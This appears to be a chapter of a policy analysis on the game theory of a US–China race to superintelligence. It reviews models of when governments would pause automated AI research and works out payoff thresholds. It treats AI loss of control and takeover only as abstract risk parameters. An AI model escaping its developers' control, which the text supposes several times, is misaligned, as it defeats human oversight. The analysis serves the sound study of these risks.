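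### The Manhattan Trap

Some writers argue that the danger should stop a race by itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what supporters of a race to superintelligence already believe and try to show that these beliefs make racing self-defeating. Their title refers to the wartime American project that built the atomic bomb, which a US congressional commission proposed as a model for AI in 2024. The argument has six steps:

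1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. A rival will therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack it.
4. If the developer loses control, a system able to defeat any army will threaten the developer too.
5. If the developer keeps control, the few people who run the system will be powerful enough to take over their own country.
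6. Racing therefore endangers the state that races, and each state will prefer restraint if it trusts the other to hold back.

Supporters of racing need the first two claims, because without them there would be little reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without provoking an attack. Its rival might not realize what is at stake, but then the rival would not be racing. The state might keep its project secret, but such a large project would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is close and neither side can spare time for safety. Secrecy also creates a further problem, because the state loses its lead if spies can steal the work, and the rival has more reason to attack if they can't.

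The threat of attack is probably the most uncertain part. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that either might take the risk to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the other side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

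The point about losing control is much stronger. A system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too, so supporters of racing can't claim that it would be overwhelming as a weapon but manageable if its developers lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely losing control is, but they argue that it is more likely with a system powerful enough to be decisive. To be decisive, the system would have to improve too fast for rivals to respond, which would leave its developers very little time to work out how to control it. This argument would be weaker if the lead built up slowly, though they think rivals would use the extra time to catch up or interfere.

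The danger to a country's own political system may not deter the people who decide whether to race. Katzke and Futerman are answering Americans who want to race to protect democracy from authoritarian rule, and those Americans would have a serious problem if victory could destroy democracy at home. But a leader who expected to run the system might see the extra power as a benefit.

The final step is the hardest to establish. Katzke and Futerman give a state 10 points if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. This is a trust game because a state that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too. That conclusion depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. Many of the dangers they describe come from competition, which makes developers rush and cut corners. A state whose rival was holding back could afford to be careful,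 so racing alone should be safer than racing against someone.

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race. The game is a trust game only if each side also prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Governments might have that preference, because a lone developer could still lose control or provoke an attack, and a government that cares only about survival gains little by dominating a rival that has stopped racing. By contrast, a government that wants dominance for its own sake might score racing alone at 12. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

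They also expect a superintelligence project to look different from most civilian AI work. Automated research is harder to separate from civilian work because companies already use it to improve the products they sell. A government could therefore end up in the situation they warn about without deciding to race.

### A case against racing with fewer assumptions

Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence giving anyone a decisive advantage. They think the United States could lose the race, that it could lead to war, and that people could lose control of the AI. Fear of a decisive advantage would be enough to create all three risks.

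They explain that racing would make loss of control more likely. Developers would have less time to solve the alignment problem and would move money and staff away from it. Secrecy would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety and for the public to debate the risks. Even responsible developers would disagree about what was safe, and the least cautious one could go ahead despite the others' concerns, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". A 2020 study they cite found 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at general human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

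This is a good argument against starting a race, and Rendall and colleagues use it mainly that way because they fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. It is less useful to a government that believes its rival is already racing and won't stop. If that government stayed out, it would certainly lose the race, and the rival could still lose control. The government may even see the unilateralist's curse as a reason to hurry, reasoning that if a reckless developer would otherwise decide everyone's future, a careful one should finish first.

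### When each side trusts itself more

Fear of losing control can speed up a race. Suppose a state thinks that it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it built superintelligence, and that its rival would have a 30 per cent chance. Suppose also that only the winner's system matters and that each side is equally likely to win. If the state races, the overall risk is half of 10 per cent plus half of 30 per cent, or 20 per cent. If it stands aside and the rival goes ahead, the risk is 30 per cent. Racing looks safer, although both states could avoid the danger by holding back together.

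| What happens | Chance of losing control, as this state sees it |
|---|---|
| Both race | 20% |
| It stands aside and the rival goes ahead | 30% |
| Both race, and the hurry adds 10 percentage points to each side's risk | 30% |
| Both hold back | 0% for as long as the restraint lasts |

The rival may make the same calculation with the numbers reversed, so that each side puts the risk of losing control at 10 per cent if it wins and 30 per cent if the other does. At least one of them must be wrong. If each is right about the other, the true risk is 30 per cent whoever wins, and neither makes the world safer by racing. Governments can easily make this mistake because each knows about its own precautions and may see little of the other's.

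Greater fear of losing control would not necessarily stop a race. If both estimates rise by 40 points, the state puts its own risk at 50 per cent and its rival's at 70. Racing then means a 60 per cent risk and standing aside means 70, so racing still looks safer by the same 10 points. Two terrified governments could therefore both race, because each trusts itself more than it trusts the other. Greater fear does, however, make a joint agreement more valuable. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

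The third row of the table shows the best answer to this reasoning. A race makes both sides less careful, and if the hurry adds 10 percentage points to each side's risk, racing is no safer than standing aside. If it adds more, racing is more dangerous. A state that expects to lose has even less reason to race for safety's sake. With a one-in-ten chance of winning and no added risk from hurry, racing reduces the danger only from 30 per cent to 28 per cent, so even a small added risk would cancel the benefit. But the table leaves out the military advantage of winning and the fear of living under a dominant rival, which could make a government race anyway.

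The example also assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever this state does. If there were only an even chance of that, standing aside would carry a 15 per cent risk and be safer than racing. Katzke and Futerman discuss a similar case, in which the United States puts its own risk of losing control at 10 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. It treats a Chinese success as no better than a Chinese accident, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building to below 10 per cent would change the decision. They conclude that states need confidence in each other's restraint more than they need to care about humanity as a whole.

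### Disagreement about the risk, and about whether engineers can fix it

Governments have no agreed estimate for such a calculation. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This figure does not measure how many expected people to lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

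Fearon is more doubtful and asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses once were. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it won't help two governments agree on how likely it is.

They may disagree even more about whether loss of control is an engineering problem that their own experts can solve. Optimism has some support, since OpenAI treats alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour, and Astra's lower number of serious flags suggests that better training can help. But people who are confident in engineering can still support limits. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for both stronger safeguards and international coordination. If a solution exists but will take years, a limit on automated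 research could provide the time to develop it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and use part of it for safety work during the intelligence explosion, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms afterwards. They add that it assumes American leaders would slow down once they were ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. Even if leaders did slow down, using a six-month lead for safety work would be worthwhile only if six months were enough, and nobody knows how long the work would take.

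Sharing safety methods would be more useful than either side working alone. If American researchers helped cut the risk the United States sees in China's work from 30 per cent to 10, racing and standing aside would both carry a 10 per cent risk, even before counting the effects of hurry. The United States could no longer claim that it had to race to keep the world safe. But a government that thought 10 per cent was low enough might then race for the prize.

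## When restraint pays: the thresholds worked out

A government that fears losing control may still race, depending on how much it fears this compared with how much it wants to win. Game theorists have built models that put figures on this trade-off. Nobody can measure most of the quantities involved, so the figures are not forecasts, but they show what would push governments towards or away from restraint.

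### Races in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise, a disaster hits every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, which also runs from 0 to 1.

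If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The trailing team then has nothing to lose and will drop every precaution if that could win it the race, so the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the top two teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

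Knowing more about a rival's progress can make this race more dangerous. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the published formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Two teams that know they are close will both cut corners, but a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether doing so would win it the race. Halving the enmity reduces the 42 per cent risk to 23 per cent, and having five teams instead of two raises it to 67 per cent.

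This result doesn't necessarily count against inspections, even though they would tell each state how close its rival is. The teams in this model have no agreement to keep, and they can't respond later to what they learn.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so that the state with the higher score usually wins but not always. They use "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small lead wins the race. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. At high decisiveness, sharing information about capabilities increases the danger, as Armstrong and his co-authors found. At lower decisiveness, it reduces the danger, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. In the paper's main illustration, the effect reverses at a decisiveness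 of 6. An intelligence explosion would probably make a race more decisive, since a state slightly ahead in time would gain a large lead in capability.

Two Cold War cases illustrate the effects. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race, but it intensified competition over satellites. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, gave the United States reliable evidence that the two sides were close, and the Americans sped up a satellite programme they had been neglecting. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

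### The choice between racing and pausing

In both models a team can adjust its level of care by small amounts, which suits a company deciding how much testing to do. A government deciding whether to accept a limit faces something closer to a yes-or-no choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each of two states only two options, to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Some intermediate lines in the derivation contain small errors, but the final formulas follow from the payoff function.

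| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between the leading and the trailing state | 0 for equal rivals |
| W | Winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) | 1 |
| C | Cost of lost control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |
| σ | Uncertainty about who will win | 0.1 |
| s | Safety level of a state that races; a state that pauses has a safety level of 1 | 0.85 |

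A safety level of 0.85 means that a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. In the equations used by Roussel and colleagues, σ determines only how much luck affects which of the two states builds superintelligence. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the equations one state always builds it. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, which makes the race highly decisive.

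The payoff that state i can expect when it faces state j is:

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C]

The first bracket covers the cases in which state i wins. The state gains 1 if its system is safe and loses C if it isn't. The second bracket covers the cases in which the rival wins. State i then gets 1 − W if the rival's system is safe, which is zero if the winner takes everything, and loses C if it isn't. The loss C is the same whichever state causes the catastrophe.

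If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability P_L = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) and the trailing state with probability P_T = 1 − P_L. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. In the main example B is 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the two states are equally matched, racing alone therefore raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

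A state pauses if doing so gives it a higher expected payoff than racing. Solving for C gives four thresholds, two for each state:

| Decision | The state pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|
| Leading state, if the trailing state pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_T − 1 |
| Leading state, if the trailing state races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P_T − 1 |
| Trailing state, if the leading state pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_L − 1 |
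| Trailing state, if the leading state races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P_L − 1 |

Each formula includes the rival's chance of winning, because a state that expects to win anyway has little to gain from extra speed.

Game theorists call an outcome stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The thresholds produce four situations. In "Preemption", a joint race is the only stable outcome. In "Trust", which is the trust game, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the trailing state races. In "Safe Harmony", a joint pause is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma falls within Preemption. In this model, both states always prefer a joint pause to a joint race, because each has the same chance of winning either way and the pause removes the danger.

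### Two equal rivals

Under the published formulas, a joint pause between equal rivals in the main example is stable once C exceeds 1.59. C would have to exceed 8.86 for a state to pause while its rival raced.

The two thresholds are far apart because pausing alone does little to reduce the danger. A state that breaks a joint pause raises its chance of winning by about 32 percentage points. It also raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to about 12 per cent, which is its 82 per cent chance of winning multiplied by the 15 per cent chance that its system escapes control. A moderate fear of catastrophe is enough to outweigh the gain. If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses gives up the same 32 points, but the risk falls only from 15 per cent to about 12. The fall is small because pausing removes the risk only if the state that paused still wins, and it has an 18 per cent chance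 of doing so.

The expected payoffs for three values of C, calculated from the published function, show the game changing:

| Outcome for one of two equal states | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.78 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.38 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.29 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, each does better by copying its rival, which is a trust game. When C is 12, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures it could be either, depending on how much weight a government gives to catastrophe.

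In a trust game with C at 2, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 79 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold falls to 48 per cent with C at 3, and to 20 per cent with C at 5. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore reduces the confidence that an agreement has to provide, well before that fear is strong enough to make either state stop alone.

A smaller prize has a similar effect. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the thresholds fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. If W is below about 0.39, a joint pause between equal rivals is stable even when C is zero. Less certainty about the winner also lowers the thresholds. With W back at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16, because speed then has less effect on who wins.

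Values of C are hard to picture, but the thresholds can be restated as the highest risk of catastrophe a government would accept to avoid defeat. A government facing certain but safe defeat, whose only escape is a gamble that ends in either a safe win or a catastrophe, would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to W/(1 + C). For equal rivals in the main example, a joint pause is stable if this maximum is below about 39 per cent, and a lone pause is worthwhile if it is below about 10 per cent, whatever the value of W. A government willing to run the "double-digit risk" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worried about would therefore hardly ever pause alone, but it might well keep to a joint pause.

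The expression W/(1 + C) also plays the same role as enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues present a loss from catastrophe larger than the prize as a departure from that model, but a low enmity produces the same preferences. The two results differ mainly because of the policies available to states. If states can cut safety a little at a time, each has a reason to cut slightly more than the other, but if they must choose between a full pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk, breaking the pause means accepting the whole risk at once. A treaty that made small violations as clear as large ones, and penalised them as heavily, would bring real governments closer to this second case.

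### When one state is ahead

A gap between the two states makes some forms of restraint easier and others harder. The ranges below come from the published formulas, with all other values the same as in the main example.

| Capability gap | Leading state's chance of winning if both make the same choice | What happens as C rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both race below 1.59; trust game from 1.59 to 8.86; both pause above 8.86 |
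| 0.1 | 73% | Both race below 2.79; trust game from 2.79 to 4.31; both pause above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Both race below 1.35; only the trailing state races from 1.35 to 3.56; both pause above 3.56 |

With a gap of 0.2, the leading state would keep to a joint pause at any value of C, because it expects to win without hurrying. The trailing state is the obstacle, because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leading state is frightened enough to pause even if the trailing state races, so the trailing state races.

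The leading state's restraint still benefits everyone. That state wins 62 per cent of the time instead of 88, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to under 6, because the careful state remains the likelier winner. A real government probably would not accept this. The model leaves out elections, and critics would say that the government had given away three quarters of its lead (0.15 out of 0.2) to a rival that had promised nothing.

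Once C passes 3.56, the trailing state would rather pause too, and the leading state pauses whatever its rival does, so a joint pause needs no trust. Equal rivals reach that point only at 8.86. An uneven race is therefore easier to stop than an even one if both governments are very afraid of losing control, but harder if they are only moderately afraid. With C at 2.5, equal rivals face a trust game, rivals with a gap of 0.1 both race, and at a gap of 0.2 only the trailing state races.

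The trust game disappears when the gap exceeds (1 − s) + σ ln s, or about 0.134, which is slightly less than the 0.15 of speed that a state gains by skipping safety. If the leading state is ahead by more than this threshold, its rival can't expect to overtake it even by skipping safety, so the leading state needs its rival's cooperation much less.

The model probably exaggerates how eagerly a state that is far behind would race. As the gap grows, the trailing state's threshold for joining a pause rises towards 4.18, even though its chance of winning approaches zero. This happens because the only downside to racing in the model is the added danger, and a state that will almost certainly lose adds hardly any. The model leaves out the chips, electricity and scarce staff that real laboratories need. Using a different model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find instead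 that if the trailing state is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### What a more dangerous race changes

In this model, a more dangerous race makes states more willing to pause together but less willing to pause alone. If the chance that a racing winner loses control rises from 15 to 30 per cent (an s of 0.7), the threshold for a joint pause between equal rivals falls from 1.59 to 0.58, while the threshold for a lone pause rises from 8.86 to 21.3.

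The second result follows from the assumption that skipping safety makes a state faster. In the formulas, a state that accepts twice the risk gets twice the speed advantage, since B = (1 − s)/σ. Against such a rival, a pausing state's chance of winning falls from 18 per cent to 5, so its caution rarely affects which system gets built.

Danger can increase without any change in speed. For example, researchers might discover that a method everyone already uses is twice as dangerous as they had thought. The first two columns of results below use the published formulas unchanged. The last two hold the speed advantage, B, at 1.5 while the risk changes, to separate the two effects.

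| Chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins | Joint pause stable above | Lone pause pays above | Joint pause, speed advantage held constant | Lone pause, speed advantage held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 | 6.77 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.3 | 0.29 | 3.06 |
| 75% | Any C | 300 | Any C | Any C |

If extra danger brings no extra speed, it makes both kinds of restraint easier, and once the danger reaches 75 per cent a state would pause alone however little it minded a catastrophe. If the danger comes from cutting corners to go faster, lone restraint becomes practically impossible. Reality is probably somewhere in between, since shortening the tests on a new model saves time but a hidden flaw in how it learned its goals does not. Bad news about the technology should therefore make governments more cautious, but news that a rival is taking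 bigger risks to get ahead could make them give up on restraint unless the rival will stop too.

A limit on automated AI research is the easiest to agree on if both sides start together, because the danger of the race makes joint restraint attractive to both, but the hardest if one state has to start alone. People who agree about how dangerous the race is can therefore disagree about how hard a limit would be to agree on, because they have different first steps in mind.

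The thresholds in the table also depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast of human extinction in these surveys is often about 5 per cent, while 38 to 51 per cent of respondents see at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. The survey questions cover different events, and none concerns a state that is racing. At 5 per cent, a joint pause requires a C of 2.93 instead of 1.59, so governments that accept the lower figure would need to regard a catastrophe as considerably worse to justify one.

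### A pause that stops nobody from winning

In this model, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk. The joint pause is therefore a careful race, closer to a limit on pace than to a halt. This helps to explain why it is so attractive, because two equally matched states each keep a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory.

A true halt is harder to sustain. Suppose that nobody builds superintelligence if both states stop, and that each values this outcome at 0.5, the same as an even chance of winning. A state that secretly carried on would be certain to win, with an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, so the halt is stable only if C exceeds 2.33. If a state valued the halt no more than safe defeat, C would have to exceed 5.67.

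A state would never gain by halting alone. Its rival would be certain to win, so the risk of catastrophe would be 15 per cent whether or not the state raced. Its expected loss would be the same either way, so no value of C could change the decision.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of a race already under way around a similar point. Each state assumes that its rival will go ahead, and a catastrophe would ruin both equally, so the loss from a catastrophe appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels out. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy a system even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. He finds that this region grows as the loss from a catastrophe rises. He concludes that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, because the winner would still take everything.

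Tan contrasts this with a RAND model in which states choose before the race begins and a high enough risk makes cooperation stable. The results are compatible because danger cancels out only to the extent that a state's own choice does not affect it. In the main example by Roussel and colleagues, it nearly cancels for a state that pauses alone, since the risk falls by less than three points. It does not cancel at all for a state deciding whether to break a joint pause. Tan's pessimism about warnings therefore applies to governments that assume their rival will advance. A disaster that persuaded both governments to reconsider at the same time could still matter a great deal.

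### Races that last longer than one move

The states in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. Real governments could slow down, watch for a response and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate, and danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. The pattern is therefore the same even when the players can react to each other. The players are firms that care about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

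In the model, firms that are level with each other show restraint by advancing together at the speed of safety research. If one is ahead, it can wait for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up, while the firm behind keeps racing. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race, because each firm may still expect the other to rush.

Information also plays a different role when players can respond to each other. If firms can hide their newest systems for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing a rival's capabilities is dangerous in a single rush to the finish. But firms need that knowledge if each is to hold back only while the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) concludes that when the risk is high, firms want to stop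 if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in first.

An agreement that was stable when the states signed it can also weaken over time. Gan (2026) models two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* and finds that joint restraint can benefit both, while restraint by only one leaves it exposed. But a joint race is also stable, and computing power keeps growing during a pause, which shortens the time a country has to respond to cheating. A single set of thresholds can't capture this, because the temptation to break the agreement rises while C and W stay the same.

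### Two governments that disagree

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same value of C. Their equations still work if the values differ, and between equal rivals the results depend on how far apart the values are. If one government puts C at 3 and the other at 1, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will race too, although it would have kept to a joint pause. If the first government put C at 12, it would pause and let its rival race. If the values were 12 and 3, both would pause, because the more frightened government would stop regardless and the other would have no reason to race against it. One very frightened government can therefore produce joint restraint without a treaty if its rival is at least moderately frightened and can see that it has stopped.

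The calculation also assumes that both states are equally safe when they race. A state might instead trust itself more than its rival, and put its own risk at 10 per cent and its rival's at 30 per cent. If both gain the same speed as in the main example, pausing alone lets the rival win 82 per cent of the time, and the overall risk is 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in a joint race. No value of C would then persuade the state to pause alone, which makes it more dependent on an agreement, but it would still keep to a joint pause if C exceeded 2.88.

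Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but worry among researchers and voters does not establish what value Washington or Beijing would give C. A government could also hide its estimate, or exaggerate it to make a rival slow down.

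### More players, at home and abroad

Treating each country as a single actor leaves out the race among its own companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 if they follow a common rule on how much computing power they give to research. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at racing speed and about 4 per cent under the common rule. Gan takes the scenario partly from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the figures are not estimates of the real danger.

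If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so most of the benefit is lost. Gan also finds that adding laboratories generally makes each one race harder. A government that wanted to pause would therefore have to bind all its companies at once, and the rival government would have to believe that it could. China faces the same problem with its own laboratories.

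Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. A president might put C at 5 for the country and still refuse a pause, because voters would immediately see its drawbacks but never the catastrophe it prevented. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a different political influence, the possibility that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. It would do the same even if that expectation were wrong.

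## Why a bargain may not hold as power shifts

A limit on automated AI research would have to last for years, and the balance of power between the states that accepted it could change greatly in that time. Two governments might both prefer a joint limit today and still refuse to sign, because each suspects that the other will later be strong enough to ignore it.

### Promises that a stronger state could break

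James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, explained this difficulty in his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is so costly that almost any dispute should have a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, yet rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. In some cases they misjudge each other because each hides or exaggerates its strength. In others they face a commitment problem, where a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. This can happen even when they understand each other perfectly and both want to avoid war.

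His model of preventive war shows how. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, so that holding it for ever is worth 10. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 1 from the fighting itself, so war is worth 4 to it. By next year its chance of winning will have fallen to 20 per cent and war will be worth only 1, so its rival will need to offer it a settlement worth only 1. Even if the rival lets it have everything this year, peace is worth only 1.9 to the declining state, with 1 coming from this year and 0.9 from next year's settlement at today's value. That is less than the 4 it expects from war today, so it does better to attack at once.

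Both states would gain if the rising one could promise to stay generous, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 had a similar fear of Russia's growing power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

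Under a limit on AI research, neither side can credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger. The trailing state fears that a limit will keep it behind. Even if the leading state complies, it can use the lead it already has and withdraw when that suits it best. The leading state fears a limit that lets its rival catch up, because the rival may then have no further use for the agreement.

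*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. If the first state to build it could guarantee to share the resulting wealth, its rivals would much prefer that to a nuclear war. But a state with a decisive advantage can by definition ignore everyone else's objections, so its rivals have little reason to trust the promises it made earlier. The post puts the chance that a lone developer would gain such an advantage at more than 50 per cent. That looks too high, given how hard it would be to disarm a nuclear power. But a smaller advantage would also weaken promises. For example, a state years ahead in cyber operations could stop sharing and suffer little for it.

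A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war. Chips could create the same problem in a deal on AI. If the United States relaxed its export controls on them in return for Chinese restraint, China would be stronger at the next negotiation. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism at work in preventive wars, in attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in bargaining over anything that affects future bargaining power.

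Fearon adds that concessions of this kind lead to war only if even the smallest of them abruptly changes the military odds. Otherwise the two sides can make small concessions and adjust as they go. This is encouraging for a limit that starts while progress is gradual. Once AI research has begun to accelerate by itself, a few extra months could abruptly change the balance of power, and even the smallest concession may be too large to make safely.

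### Precautions that look like threats

Even states that want nothing from each other can end up in an arms race, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe (Jervis 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. Similarly, an AI system that finds weaknesses in a country's own power grid can find them in a rival's. Precautions against cheating could also look threatening. If one state kept spare chips ready in case the other broke the agreement, it would look as if it were planning to break the agreement itself.

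Jervis also stresses that leaders can't bind their successors. Even if a Chinese government completely trusted one American president, it couldn't be sure it could trust the next. American officials can't know who will lead China in ten years or what that person will want.

How much this matters depends on what a state would lose if its rival cheated. A state that could survive the loss can wait for clear evidence before it reacts, which makes it easier to trust others. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The disagreement over whether a lead in AI would be decisive is much the same, and people's views on it largely determine whether they think their country can safely enter an agreement.

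Officials may also fail to consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo set out what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, and favoured building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### A single decision

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build a simple model of these incentives for RAND, an American research organization. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the model, two equal states each choose to develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety.

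The state that gets AGI first gains A, and the other gains B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful state still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

A state that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable, which makes it a trust game. With assumed values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.2 for x, the gain is 24:

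| Outcome for one state | Payoff | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 20 |
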